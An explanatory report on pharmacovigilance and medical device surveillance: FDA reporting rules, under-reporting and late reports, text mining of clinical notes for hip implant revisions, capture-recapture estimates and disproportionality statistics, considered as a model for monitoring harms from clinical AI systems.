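# Detecting harms from deployed AI systems in downstream records: what drug and medical device surveillance offers and where it fails to transfer

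## How drugs and medical devices are watched after they go on sale

Post-market surveillance, called pharmacovigilance when it covers medicines, means collecting and analysing evidence on a product's safety after it has gone on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for drugs, vaccines and medical devices. Most of the evidence comes from reports of adverse events, which are harmful occurrences during or after the use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. The FDA has been processing about 6 million such reports a year, on products ranging from heart implants to animal feed.

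### What trials before approval miss

Regulators approve drugs based on clinical trials, which are usually too small to reliably detect rare harms. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual maximum as about 3,000 participants. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, the low end of the range that drug labels call rare (one in 1,000 to one in 10,000). A trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people will produce 0.3 cases on average, and the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 26%. Raising that chance to 95% would take roughly 30,000 people. Even then, a single case would be weak evidence against the drug, because liver failure also occurs in people who never took it. Once a million patients have taken the drug, the same risk produces about 100 cases.

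Trial patients also differ from those treated after approval, because trials tend to leave out the youngest and oldest people, those with several diseases and those taking other medicines. A trial that follows its patients for one year cannot show a harm that takes five years to develop. After approval, doctors also prescribe drugs off-label, meaning for a condition or a group of patients that the regulator did not approve, and the approval trials may have no data on these uses.

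Devices often go on sale with less evidence than drugs. Most reach the market on non-clinical data or on clinical trials with design limitations, according to researchers quoted by Healthcare Purchasing News in *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory Deadline* (2025). Serious problems with both drugs and devices do surface later. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) traces these withdrawals through the world literature. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, from RAPS, describes a JAMA study which found that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade had serious recalls, and that the recalled devices had no consistent features that would have identified them beforehand.

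### One report, from the ward to the regulator

Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, stops working. The patient's blood pressure collapses, and the patient survives with a lasting injury. Who has to report this, and to whom, depends on who learns of it. The table draws on two FDA pages, *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* and *eMDR*, and on the trade news site MedTech Dive.

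| Who learns of the event | Duty to the FDA | Duty to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, malfunctions | – |
| Importer | Deaths, serious injuries | Deaths, serious injuries, malfunctions |
| Hospital or other user facility | Deaths | Deaths, serious injuries |
| Distributor | None, but must keep records | None |
| Clinician or patient | None (may report) | None (may report) |

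Because the patient survived, the hospital must report the case to the pump's manufacturer but doesn't have to report it to the FDA. The nurse who found the pump can choose to submit a spontaneous report herself. So the FDA will most likely learn of the case from the company whose product is under suspicion. The FDA then publishes the report in MAUDE, its public database of device reports.

The manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report the event after becoming aware of it, or five days if the event calls for action to prevent a risk of substantial harm to public health. FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices Under Emergency Use Authorization (EUA)* gives the shorter deadline as five calendar days, while MedTech Dive gives it as five working days. Any delay at the hospital before the manufacturer learns of the event does not count toward the deadline.

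Much of the form consists of choices from fixed lists. The manufacturer marks the event as a death, an injury or a malfunction. It picks the reporter's occupation from a list that includes physician and attorney, and the location from one that includes operating rooms and playgrounds. The FDA's download page, *MDR Data Files*, lists 885 codes for what went wrong with a device, such as "Pumping Stopped", and 1,144 for what happened to the patient. Other fields hold the brand name, model, lot number and unique device identifier (a standard product code), and record whether the manufacturer got the device back and examined it. The narrative section contains a free-text description of the event and any remarks the manufacturer adds. The FDA removes trade secrets, personal details and the name of the hospital before publication.

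In 2024, the FDA stopped accepting manufacturers' first reports if they lacked the full set of event codes, according to its *eMDR System Enhancements*. But a code can carry almost no information. In the FDA's counts for June to October 2026, the third most common device problem was "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem", with 71,178 entries. Another 17,327 entries were coded as insufficient information, and 13,293 as having no suitable code. Some of these entries are accurate, since a patient can react badly to an implant that works as designed. When they are not, only the report's narrative could explain what happened.

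The number of device records in MAUDE's files grew from 304,407 for 2010 to 2,888,001 for 2025. One event can produce several records, so these figures are not counts of separate events. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a volunteer all report the same problem with a pump, the database gets four records.

Drug reports follow a similar path, and patients, caregivers, clinicians and manufacturers can all submit them. Instead of a model and lot number, they give the drug's name, dose, dates and batch, the reason it was prescribed, and the patient's other medicines. The other medicines are important because one of them is often the most likely alternative explanation for the reported harm.

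### Waiting for reports and searching for cases

The FDA describes MAUDE as passive surveillance, meaning that the agency waits for somebody to notice a harm, suspect the product and report it. Active surveillance uses records kept for other reasons, such as insurance claims, hospital records or a registry of everyone with a certain implant. The investigator finds the people who used the product, counts what happened to them, and does the same for similar people who did not use it. The FDA's Sentinel system works this way, mainly for drugs. The agency sends one query to many insurers and health systems, which run it on their own data and return summary results.

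Searches of health records don't depend on anyone suspecting the drug. They count a heart attack six months after a patient starts a new drug even if no doctor connected the two. But the investigator usually has to choose in advance which harm to look for, and can find only harms that are recorded in searchable form. A report from a nurse who notices something puzzling can describe a harm that nobody had thought to search for.

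In practice the two overlap. Some MAUDE reports come from registries, electronic health records or claims, which an exemption allows certain manufacturers to use as sources. A March 2025 BMJ editorial called MAUDE "a useful adjunct to active surveillance efforts" and argued that device safety ultimately depends on data from routine care (reported in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*).

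### Missing reports and late reports

The standard estimate of how much passive surveillance misses comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries. In these studies, researchers looked intensively for drug reactions, for instance by monitoring every patient in a practice or hospital, then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. Across the studies, a median of 94% of reactions went unreported.

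The spread around that median is arguably a bigger problem than the median itself. In the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% of reactions went unreported, so a hundred reports could stand for about 550 reactions or for 5,000. Nothing in the reports shows which, so no single multiplier can correct for the missing ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether doctors are more likely to report serious reactions. In the general-practice studies that made the comparison, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for serious ones. In the hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin detach, is hard to overlook, yet Canada's reporting programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes over six years, according to the review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The same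 review cites an Australian hospital where 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. Local habit seems to affect reporting at least as much as severity does.

The newer evidence on devices comes from surveys. A 2026 meta-analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, pooled the answers of several thousand health professionals. About 45% had seen a device-related adverse event, and about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from different sets of studies, and answers varied enormously from study to study, so the ratio is only a rough guide. It also doesn't measure how many events each person saw and did not report.

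Reports that do arrive may be late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared the date a manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report, for the 4,432,548 manufacturer reports received between September 2019 and December 2022.

| Time from awareness to FDA receipt | Reports | Share |
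|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group announced that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That total combines the last three rows of the table and includes reports without a usable date, which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports, or 13.5%, can be confirmed as late. Another 15.5% cannot be checked, which is itself a defect in a system with a legal deadline. Two-thirds of the late reports were more than six months old when they arrived. They included 1,004 reports of deaths, and that count is probably low because manufacturers often file deaths as injuries or malfunctions.

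Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Infusion pumps and glucose monitors were among the devices with many late reports. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on the highest-risk class of device were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class. Everhart and colleagues could not tell why companies reported late or whether the delays harmed anyone.

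Some events reach the FDA only in summary reports, which cover many events at once. From 1997 until it closed the programme in 2019, the agency let certain manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets, which the public could not see, instead of individual reports. Manufacturers reported more than 480,000 injuries and malfunctions this way in 2017 alone, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*. A BMJ study found in November 2026 that summary reporting had continued after the programme closed, under exemptions that the agency did not announce. According to Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*, the study found that 57% of the summary reports named no device or use problem, and that 11% were wrongly presented as describing a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events from the count.

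### From MAUDE to the Adverse Event Monitoring System

On March 11, 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is to replace seven databases, including MAUDE. AEMS is the FDA's existing drug database, renamed and extended, as Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System*. Device reports were due to move to AEMS by the end of May. The FDA later set July 27 for connecting the device reporting channel, and in mid-August *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (The Capitol Forum, 2026) still described MAUDE as a database updated monthly.

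A MAUDE search covers ten years and returns at most 500 records. If the device side of AEMS comes to match the drug side, users will be able to sort and chart reports going back to 1986, according to Morgan Lewis' law firm note *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), and new reports will appear in near real time.

The reports entering the database stay much the same. Companies have the same duty to report, and they use the same format and address. Faster publication saves at most a few weeks compared with MAUDE's monthly cycle, which helps little when a manufacturer has held a report for six months. The FDA also repeats familiar warnings that AEMS contains duplicate, incomplete and unverified reports, that a report does not establish cause, and that the data cannot be used to calculate rates.

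### The five links

Those warnings, read together with the FDA's similar list for MAUDE, amount to a description of what a report lacks. Turned around, they give the chain that any surveillance of a product needs, whichever records it uses:

1. A recorded harm. Somebody wrote down that the patient's blood pressure collapsed.
2. An identified product. The record shows which pump it was, down to the model and preferably the lot or software version.
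3. A count of the exposed. Forty collapses among 1,000 patients on the pump and forty among a million are very different findings. This count is the denominator that turns a number of harms into a rate.
4. A comparison. Very sick patients collapse on every brand of pump, so the rate needs another rate beside it, from similar patients on a different pump or on none.
5. A judgment of cause. Someone has to decide whether the pump did it, or the illness, or the drug inside the pump.

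A good spontaneous report supplies the first two links and some material for the fifth. It supplies nothing for the third, so the FDA warns against using MAUDE to estimate rates, track them over time or compare devices. Active surveillance exists largely to supply the third and fourth links.

In 2021 Peter Embí, a specialist in biomedical informatics, proposed doing for algorithms what pharmacovigilance does for drugs, and called it algorithmovigilance. Embí (2024), in *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance*, defines it as the scientific work of evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care, and describes a system at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that combines monitoring dashboards with the capture of adverse events. The case for it resembles the case for monitoring drugs, but the evidence before sale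 is even thinner. Of the 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found three with studies of outcomes such as death or readmission. An algorithm's performance can also shift when the patients, the equipment or the surrounding software change. Balendran and colleagues, who developed the proposal in most detail, observe that existing monitoring consists mostly of automatic logs and statistical tests on a model's error rates, which don't record the clinical setting in which an error occurred. They would adopt five practices from drug safety: evaluation after approval, case reports, standard vocabularies, assessment of cause, and publication of known harms. Their case reports would include the AI system's version, its hardware and software, how its input data was processed,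 and the sequence of events before the error. They also want a table of known harms for each system, sorted by seriousness and frequency, but calculating frequency requires counting who used the system, which is not one of the five practices.

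## Finding harms in free text that codes leave out

Hospitals code operations so that they can bill for them. They don't bill for a hip that still aches a year after surgery, a loose implant that the surgeon has decided to watch, or an operation at another hospital that the patient mentions, so these usually appear only in a doctor's notes. A search of coded data misses them. A search of the notes can find them, but it can also produce errors, because a sentence containing the words "hip revision" may describe an operation that took place last week, one from ten years ago, or one that the patient turned down.

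In *Medical device surveillance with electronic health records* (2019), Callahan, Fries and colleagues looked for harms from hip replacements in clinical notes at Stanford Health Care. They used billing codes to pick out 6,583 patients with a hip replacement from about 1.7 million adults treated between 1995 and 2014. They then searched the notes to find out which implant each patient had, whether it had caused complications, and whether the patient was in pain. The complication that matters most here is revision, a further operation to remove or replace part of the implant.

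### From surgeons' notes to a list of events

Implant names were relatively easy to extract. An artificial hip has a stem, which sits in the thigh bone, and a cup, which sits in the pelvis. Surgeons usually write the manufacturer and model into the operative report, whereas no similar record names the chatbot a person used. A dictionary of product names and string matching were enough to find the implant names. But 782 patients had no operative report on file and another 807 had reports that named no model, which left 4,994 patients.

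Complications are harder to identify, because a sentence can mention an infection and an implant even when the infection is elsewhere in the body. The software therefore paired every complication term with every implant term in the same sentence. A pair counted as positive only if the note described that complication, in that implant, at the time of writing. Past complications counted as negatives, as did those the doctor had ruled out or was only considering. The software handled pain the same way, pairing pain terms with body parts instead of implants.

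The usual way to automate such a judgment is to train a classifier on thousands of examples that doctors have labelled by hand. Callahan and colleagues avoided most of the hand labelling through weak supervision, training on labels that are quick to produce but partly wrong. They wrote 50 short rules, called labelling functions, each based on something an expert knows about clinical notes. One rule is that a complication listed under "Past Medical History" is not current. For each pair, a rule returns true, false or no answer.

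These votes overlap and contradict each other, and nobody knows in advance how good each rule is. A statistical model estimates that from how often the rules agree, without any correct answers to check against. That sounds impossible, but an invented example with three rules shows how it can work. Suppose rules A and B agree on 74% of pairs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If the rules make their mistakes independently, two rules with accuracies a and b agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which rearranges to:

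2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The three agreement rates give 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the left-hand side. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64. Assuming A does better than chance, it is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C.

The model can then weight the votes by accuracy. If A votes true while B and C vote false, a simple majority would label the pair false. If true and false were equally likely to begin with, the weighted odds that the pair is true are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.3/0.7), or about 0.96. The model therefore labels the pair 49% true, which reflects how uncertain the answer is.

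The method's main weakness is that it assumes the rules make mistakes independently. Two rules that rely on the same faulty detector of negations ("no sign of infection") will agree when they are both wrong, and the method will then overestimate the accuracy of both.

The next step was to train a neural network on these probabilistic labels. The network was an LSTM, which processes a sentence word by word while keeping a memory of what came before. The rules catch only the phrasings their writers thought of, while the network works from the words themselves and can pick up other phrasings. For complications, a majority vote of the rules had a recall (the share of real cases found) of 31.7%. The network had a recall of 61.1%, with slightly better precision (the share of flagged cases that are real). A network trained on just 150 hand-labelled notes did worse than the one trained on probabilistic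 labels, with precision of 50.8% and recall of 47.1%.

| What the software extracted | Precision | Recall | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant manufacturer and model | 96.3% | 98.5% | 500 operative reports |
| Pain and its location | 80.2% | 82.5% | 100 notes |
| Complication of an implant | 82.6% | 61.1% | 633 notes |

Human annotators supplied the correct answers for these tests. Their agreement score on complications was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements came from one annotator overlooking something another had spotted.

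Accuracy also varied a lot between complications. The preprint of *Medical device surveillance with electronic health records* (2019) reports 90.7% precision and 84.5% recall for infections. For revisions, which the main result depends on, precision was 75.5% and recall was 58.7%, both below average. The revision test set contained only 63 mentions, so the precision figure works out to 37 correct out of 49 flagged, and the true value could easily be anywhere from the low 60s to the mid 80s.

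### 78 revisions in the codes, 504 in the notes

To compare implants, Callahan and colleagues kept only the 2,704 patients with a single hip replacement, one stem and one cup, so that they would not blame the wrong implant for a complication. They found:

| Where the revision appeared | Revisions |
|---|---|
| Billing codes | 78 |
| Clinical notes | 504 |
| Both | 63 |
| Either | 519 |

The paper describes the 504 as "additional", but 63 of them were already in the codes, so the notes added 441.

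A raw count per implant would not be a fair comparison, since some patients had their hip replaced in 1995 and others in 2013. Survival analysis deals with this by using the time from each patient's operation to the first revision, or to the end of the patient's records if there was none. The team used a Cox model, in which a patient's rate of revision at time t is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

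Here h₀(t) is a baseline rate that all patients share, and the x's are the patient's implant, age, gender, race, ethnicity and a score for other illnesses. If an implant's coefficient is β, its revision rate is exp(β) times that of the reference implant.

The implants did not differ detectably when only coded revisions were counted (p = 0.8), but they did when the notes were included (p < 0.001). Both p-values come from a log-rank test, which compares each group's revisions with the number expected if all groups had the same risk.

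Much of this is due to the number of revisions. As a rough guide, suppose two equally common implants shared the revisions about evenly. With 78 revisions in all, one implant's rate would need to be about 1.6 times the other's to reach statistical significance. With 519, a ratio of 1.2 would be enough. The Stanford patients had more than ten combinations of stem and cup, so a difference would be even harder to detect with 78 revisions. The p-value of 0.8 is therefore not good evidence that the implants performed alike.

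The larger number only helps if the extra revisions are real, or at least if the mistakes fall evenly across implants. Uneven mistakes can create a false difference instead of just blurring a true one, and the study's results on pain suggest that this is a real concern. Patients with one combination, the DePuy Duraloc cup and AML stem, had hip pain in their notes at 3% of the rate for the reference implant in the year after surgery. A hip implant is very unlikely to reduce pain by 97% compared with another standard one. More likely, those patients had fewer or shorter notes at Stanford, perhaps because they went elsewhere for follow-up. That would also reduce the number of revisions found in their notes, real or false.

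Callahan and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of documentation varied and that they could not adjust for the surgeon, who often chooses the implant. They call the findings exploratory and say they do not establish cause. One pain result is easier to believe than the others, which is that patients who later had a coded revision averaged 4.97 mentions of hip pain beforehand, against 3.23 for patients with no revision. Mentions of pain in the notes may therefore give early warning of a failing implant, although people with a failing implant also see their doctors more.

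### How many revisions did both sources miss?

Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, can use two incomplete lists of the same events to estimate how many events are on neither. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that ecologists catch and tag some animals, release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch have tags. For diseases and harms, each list is like a catch, and a case on both lists is like a tagged animal caught again.

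Callahan and colleagues did not make such an estimate, but their counts are enough for one. Of the 78 revisions in the codes, 63 (81%) were also in the notes. If the notes captured 81% of all revisions, coded or not, then the 504 they contained are 81% of the total:

78 × 504 / 63 = 624

Since 519 appeared in at least one source, 105 would be missing from both. Chapman's formula, a variant for small samples used in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*, gives (79 × 505 / 64) − 1, or 622. Chance alone would give this estimate a margin of error of about 60 either way.

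Drug safety researchers have used capture-recapture to measure under-reporting. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, a study of drug-induced kidney injuries in France, found that the national database of spontaneous reports contained 6.1% of the cases, while a group of patients whom researchers assessed specifically for such injuries included 75%.

However, the figure of 624 for the Stanford hips is unreliable, because it is valid only if every flagged revision is real and the two sources are independent, and neither condition holds.

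A false positive, meaning a revision that the software reports but that never happened, will rarely have a matching billing code. It adds to the 504 without adding to the 63, so the estimate rises in proportion to the error. The table shows how the estimate changes with precision, assuming that the codes and the 63 matches are all correct.

| Share of the 504 that are real | Real revisions in the notes | Real revisions in either source | Share of 2,704 patients | Capture-recapture estimate |
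|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 504 | 519 | 19.2% | 624 |
| 75.5% (the preprint's figure) | 381 | 396 | 14.6% | 472 |
| 50% | 252 | 267 | 9.9% | 312 |
| 25% | 126 | 141 | 5.2% | 156 |

Dependence between the sources has the opposite effect. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the estimate comes out too low when a case on one list is more likely than average to be on the other. This is almost certainly so at Stanford, because a revision done there produces both a bill and an operative report, while one done at another hospital produces no Stanford bill and perhaps a single passing mention in a Stanford note. The notes therefore probably capture far fewer than 81% of the uncoded revisions. If they captured half, the 441 revisions found only in the notes would imply 882 uncoded revisions, and adding the 78 coded ones would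 give a total of 960.

*Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* shows that the problem also occurs outside hip data. It counted whooping cough cases from several sources, corrected for false positives, and found that every pair of sources was dependent. The French review recommends using at least three sources, because dependence can't be detected with only two, but it found only one study that had used three.

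*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) describes a better approach, in which the second source is a sample of patients, drawn independently of the first source, whose records somebody reviews carefully. For the Stanford hips, a surgeon could read the complete records of perhaps 300 of the 2,704 patients, picked at random. A random draw cannot depend on what the codes contain, so the problem doesn't arise. The same 300 charts would also show how many of the revisions flagged by the software were false.

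### Checking 19% against the registries

If each of the 519 revisions belonged to a different patient, 19% of the patients had one. Average follow-up for the whole Stanford cohort was 5.3 years. The usual revision rate is far lower in national joint registries, which record hip replacements and revisions across a country.

*Cumulative risk of revision after primary total hip arthroplasty in registries internationally* (Combescure, Smith and colleagues, 2025) pooled results for selected implants from eight registries. About 3% of hips had needed a revision after 5 years, 4.0% to 4.5% after 10, and 5.1% to 6.7% after 15. The paper also cites American figures of 3.0% at 5 years and 4.8% at 10. Long-term results are even better for modern bearing materials. *Survivorship of modern total hip replacement to 30 years* (2026) reports that 6.4% had needed a revision after 20 years.

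Some Stanford patients had older implants, so those figures may be too low for a fair comparison. Registry data from Australia, New Zealand and four Nordic countries, which include more of the older implants, give 10.6% at 15 years. One of the worst results Combescure and colleagues found was 16.6% at 15 years, for a popular stem combined with a metal-on-metal cup. The Stanford patients would have to have done worse than that, on average, in about a third of the time. The 19% also slightly understates the Stanford rate, because it is a simple proportion that counts patients with short records as if their hips had lasted.

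The 78 coded revisions, however, come to 2.9% of patients, almost exactly the registry figure for five years. This might be a coincidence, because codes must miss operations at other hospitals. The coded share was 5.8% in the full cohort of 6,583, so the restriction to one stem and one cup seems to have removed many patients who had had a revision. If so, the true share among the remaining 2,704 should be lower than usual.

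Operations at other hospitals are real harms that only the notes could reveal, and they explain well why the codes contain so few revisions. But they cannot explain why the total exceeds the national rate unless Stanford's patients were unusually prone to revision, because national registries count revisions at other hospitals too. A university hospital does attract difficult cases, but a sixfold difference from that alone would be remarkable.

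Misdated operations are another possible explanation. Callahan and colleagues designed the system to ignore past events, but a note from 2012 may mention a 2004 revision without giving its date or putting it under a heading that marks it as history. That revision may also have been on the other hip. The team excluded patients with more than one hip replacement in Stanford's records, but this would miss patients whose first hip was replaced elsewhere. The cohort also included people who had other hip surgery before receiving an artificial hip. Removing the old screws and plates is not a revision, but a note describing it could look much like one.

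The software also misread some sentences, such as discussions of whether to operate. Its precision of 75.5% means that about a quarter of the mentions it flagged were wrong, but the survival analysis counts patients. Precision per patient will usually be lower, because real operations tend to come up repeatedly in a record while mistakes are scattered. For example, if ten patients had a revision and the software correctly flagged six mentions in each one's notes, but also made 20 false flags scattered over 20 other patients, precision would be 60 out of 80 (75%) per mention and 10 out of 30 (33%) per patient. The records were also long enough to give the software many chances to make a mistake, since it found hip or other pain in about 85 notes per patient. If only 15% of the roughly 2,600 patients without a coded revision had one misread sentence, that would yield about 390 false revisions.

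Misdated and misread operations probably account for most of the 441. If the true share lay between the registries' 3% and 10.6%, between about 80 and 290 of the 2,704 patients had a revision. The codes missed nearly three-quarters of these patients if the number was near 290, which would make searching the notes well worthwhile, but almost none if it was near 80. The published figures don't show which is closer to the truth, because the team tested the software on mentions and had no need to measure how often it was right about a patient.

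### Deaths filed as something else

Investigators can also use free text to check a code on the same form. In *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, Lalani and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how often reporters file a death as an injury, a malfunction or something else. They searched MAUDE narratives dating from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for terms that suggest a death, such as "patient expired".

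The search found 290,141 reports that suggested a death. Reporters had marked 151,145 of them as deaths and put the remaining 138,996 in other categories. The team read a random sample of 1,000 of these 138,996 and found that the patient had died in 23% of them. Scaled up, that is about 31,552 deaths filed under the wrong category, or 17% of the 182,697 deaths the study identified.

The 23% also means that nobody had died in about three-quarters of the reports that contained a death-related term but had another label. Counting keyword hits without reading the reports would have overstated the number of misfiled deaths more than fourfold.

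The FDA objected to the conclusion. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that a word like "death" has to be considered in the context of the whole report. In *Medical device-related deaths being 'miscategorized' in key US database, study finds*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), the agency replied that many of the reports concerned the highest-risk class of device, whose users are often very ill and may die of their illness. The FDA now says on its MAUDE page that a report that mentions a death "would not, and should not, be classified as a death" unless the reporter believes that the device was or may have been a factor.

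This is a reasonable objection to part of the count. If a heart pump's alarm fails and the patient dies of cancer two months later, "malfunction" is the right label. These pumps were the most common device in the reports the search found, at 13.3%. But Lalani and colleagues point out that the FDA also requires the death label when the cause of death is unknown, and the agency's reply doesn't address those cases. The label also depends on what the reporter believes, and in more than 95% of reports the reporter is the manufacturer. The 31,552 is therefore best taken as the number of reports in which a patient died and the label did not show it, of which a smaller, unknown number broke the rules.

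How much the death label matters depends on whether people read the reports that lack it. Lalani and colleagues write that death is the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews every report, whereas the FDA says it reviews all reports. Both could be true if the FDA counts automated screening as review. MAUDE gained about 8,000 device records a day in 2025, so it seems unlikely that a person studies each one. Madris Kinard, a co-author and former FDA official whose company made the search software, urged the agency to adopt such tools at once, though she said people would still have to read the reports.

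### What language models have changed

Callahan and colleagues needed 50 hand-written rules, a model to combine them and a network trained on thousands of notes. With a large language model, an investigator can instead describe the harm in a paragraph of plain English and attach the note. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review from 2026, covers 26 studies that apply language models to clinical notes and similar records. In one of the best results it describes, GPT-4 identified the names of drug reactions with an F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, of 0.921. Callahan's network scored 0.70 for implant complications. The gap overstates GPT-4's advantage, because finding the name of a reaction in a sentence is easier than deciding whether the patient is having it now and which product is involved.

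Guillot, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical notes*. They used notes from the University of California, San Francisco, on patients who had received CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment made from the patient's own modified immune cells. They gave GPT-4 instructions but no examples, and compared its answers with those of two human evaluators. The therapy is known to cause a runaway immune reaction and a related brain syndrome, and doctors grade both on standard scales.

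According to an earlier version of the paper, the model did very well at detecting and grading these two, and somewhat less well at dating them and identifying the treatment given for them. Its performance varied when it was asked to find any adverse event, and the researchers advise caution in using it that way.

That pattern is a problem for surveillance because notes are most valuable for harms that nobody has thought to code, and those harms also lack a standard name or scale. Dates matter as well, as the Stanford revisions show. The GPT-4 version in the study is from March 2023 and was several generations old by the time the paper appeared. Current models can probably do better on the same notes, but they still can't supply a date that the doctor left out.

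Researchers are trying language models and related methods on other kinds of record. Cheligeer, Southern and colleagues (2025), in *Utilizing large language models for detecting hospital-acquired conditions*, looked for blood clots in the lungs that developed during a hospital stay. Katz, Dhankar and colleagues (2026), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, searched family doctors' records in Manitoba for drug reactions that led the doctor to switch medicines. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Framework for Adverse Drug Event Identification Using Large Language Models*, combined a language model with a system that retrieves relevant reference text to identify adverse drug events in Chinese clinical notes.

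Accuracy figures from a second hospital are much harder to find. *Structured Semantics from Unstructured Notes* (2025) warns that clinical text models that work well on an institution's own data can perform significantly worse in another health system, and that the field has no standard way to measure the drop. This is partly because notes differ between hospitals, depending on local habits, billing practices and individual doctors' styles. Callahan and colleagues add that some record systems may encourage doctors to describe complications in more detail than others do.

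Differences between hospitals in the share of complications the software finds matter a great deal when investigators pool hospitals to compare products, though they may not matter much to a single hospital counting its own complications. Suppose the software finds 80% of complications in one hospital's notes and 50% in another's, and each hospital uses a different implant. Two equally safe implants will then appear to differ by a factor of 1.6, and adding more patients will make the false difference more statistically significant. To correct for this, someone at each hospital has to read a random sample of complete patient records to estimate the software's error rates there, and repeat the work whenever the hospital changes its record system or the investigators switch to a new model.

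## How counts of cases become a safety signal

Reports and clinical notes yield a list of cases, and investigators have two main ways to decide whether the list is longer than it should be. Disproportionality analysis uses only reports, and checks whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of a product's reports. Sequential testing follows people known to have used the product and compares the number of events among them with the number expected. It repeats this comparison as new data arrives, whereas the survival analysis of the Stanford hips was run once on two decades of data. Either method can produce a signal, which is evidence strong enough to justify an investigation but not to prove that the product caused the harm.

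### Comparing a product's reports with all the others

Suppose a database holds 10,000 drug reports. Of these, 200 are about a new drug and 120 are about liver failure.

| | Liver failure | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 (a) | 180 (b) | 200 |
| All other drugs | 100 (c) | 9,700 (d) | 9,800 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of liver failure among the new drug's reports with the share among all other reports:

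PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (20/200) / (100/9,800) = 9.8

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad/bc = (20 × 9,700) / (180 × 100) = 10.8

The two are close whenever the event is a small part of the reports. *Early postmarketing reporting patterns of resmetirom in FAERS*, an analysis of reports on a liver drug in the FDA's drug database, gives the usual 95% confidence interval for the ROR:

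exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

Here the interval is 6.5 to 17.8. About three-quarters of the sum under the square root comes from 1/20, so the interval is wide mainly because there were few liver failures on the new drug.

The Bayesian information component (IC) starts from the number of reports to expect if the drug and the event had nothing to do with each other. The new drug has 2% of all reports, so it should have 2% of the 120 liver failures, or 2.4. The 20 observed reports are 8.3 times as many. The formula in *Signals of interstitial lung disease with novel antineoplastic agents in ovarian cancer* adds a half to both numbers and takes the logarithm to base 2, so that each extra unit means a doubling:

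IC = log₂[(20 + 0.5) / (2.4 + 0.5)] = 2.8

The added halves keep tiny counts from producing large IC values. With one report observed and 0.01 expected, the raw ratio is 100, but the IC is only 1.6. The lower end of its 95% interval is −2.2, compared with 2.1 for the new drug.

The ovarian cancer study counted a signal if the data met any one of three conditions: at least three reports with a PRR of 2 or more and a chi-square statistic of 4 or more; an ROR interval entirely above 1; or an IC interval entirely above 0. The new drug easily meets all three. Requiring only one condition raises more false alarms than requiring all three.

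### Why the ratios don't measure risk

Like the reports, these ratios do not include the number of people who took the drug, so they cannot show how likely a patient is to suffer liver failure.

The ratios also depend on what else people report. If the new drug had 80 other reports instead of 180, its PRR would double to 19.6, even with the same number of liver failures. If a second drug were twice as dangerous in every respect, with 40 liver failures and 360 other reports, its PRR would still be 9.8. So a drug can have a high ratio because it causes few other complaints, and a drug that causes many kinds of harm can have an unremarkable ratio for each one.

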